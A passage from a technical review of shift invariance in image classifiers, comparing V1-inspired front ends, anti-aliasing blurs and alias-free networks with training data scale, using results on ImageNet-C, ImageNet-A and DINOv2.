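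The evidence on V1 front ends comes from much smaller models and datasets. Dapello, Piper and their colleagues trained only CNN back ends, on ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet, so their experiments can't show how a V1 front end would work with a large transformer or web-scale training. In the EVNet results, the loss of clean accuracy was smallest with ResNet-50, so a still larger network might lose less. But PRIME augmentation removed most of the gain on ImageNet-C, and a larger and more varied training set might have the same effect. The gain under white-box attacks remained, so a test at larger scale would be most informative there.

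A V1-inspired front end is also harder to add to an existing model than a blur, because the layers after it have to be retrained, whereas a network with Zhang's blurs can be fine-tuned from its pretrained weights.

### Can data replace built-in invariance?

Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn invariance only for images like their training images, which they call partial invariance. This helps explain why these studies seem to disagree. A classifier that used only an image's power spectrum, meaning the strength of each frequency, would be fully invariant, because a cyclic shift moves the waves without changing their strength.

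If training gives only partial invariance, more data should make failures rarer, because more photographs will resemble something in the training set. Some failures would remain on unusual images. The results fit this fairly well. DINOv2 is much steadier than a plain transformer trained on ImageNet, but less steady on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A than on ordinary ones.

DINOv2's failures are the strongest sign that part of the problem is structural. When Shifman and Weiss moved the window across a photograph of a golf ball one pixel at a time, the probability that the network gave to the correct class changed sharply within a few pixels. For other photographs, the probability rose and fell in regular waves, which they attribute to the grid of non-overlapping patches. Errors that came only from a lack of similar training images would not be expected to repeat at regular intervals.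 The Alias-Free Convnet, trained only on ImageNet, is far steadier than a model trained on 2 billion images, which also suggests that scale has not removed the effect of coarse sampling.

However, the effects of aliasing can be small even when it is built into the architecture. ConvNeXt-L still aliases, and a random one-pixel shift changes its prediction for about 2% of photographs. Michaeli and Soudry's larger XCiT was also more stable than the smaller one before either was modified, although alias-free operations removed about the same share of the remaining failures at both sizes.

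For average accuracy, Gunasekar's results and the timm pairs favour data, since the blur adds little or nothing to shifted training images and a strong recipe. For the stability of individual predictions, a larger network closes much of the gap and crop selection closes most of the rest. Built-in invariance helps most clearly with the stability of representations under small shifts, where ConvNeXt-L and the web-scale models remain well behind a small alias-free network. The architectural changes have the least support at scale on ImageNet-C, where anti-aliasing improved mCE by about one point in Lee and colleagues' strong network and AutoAugment improved it by five.
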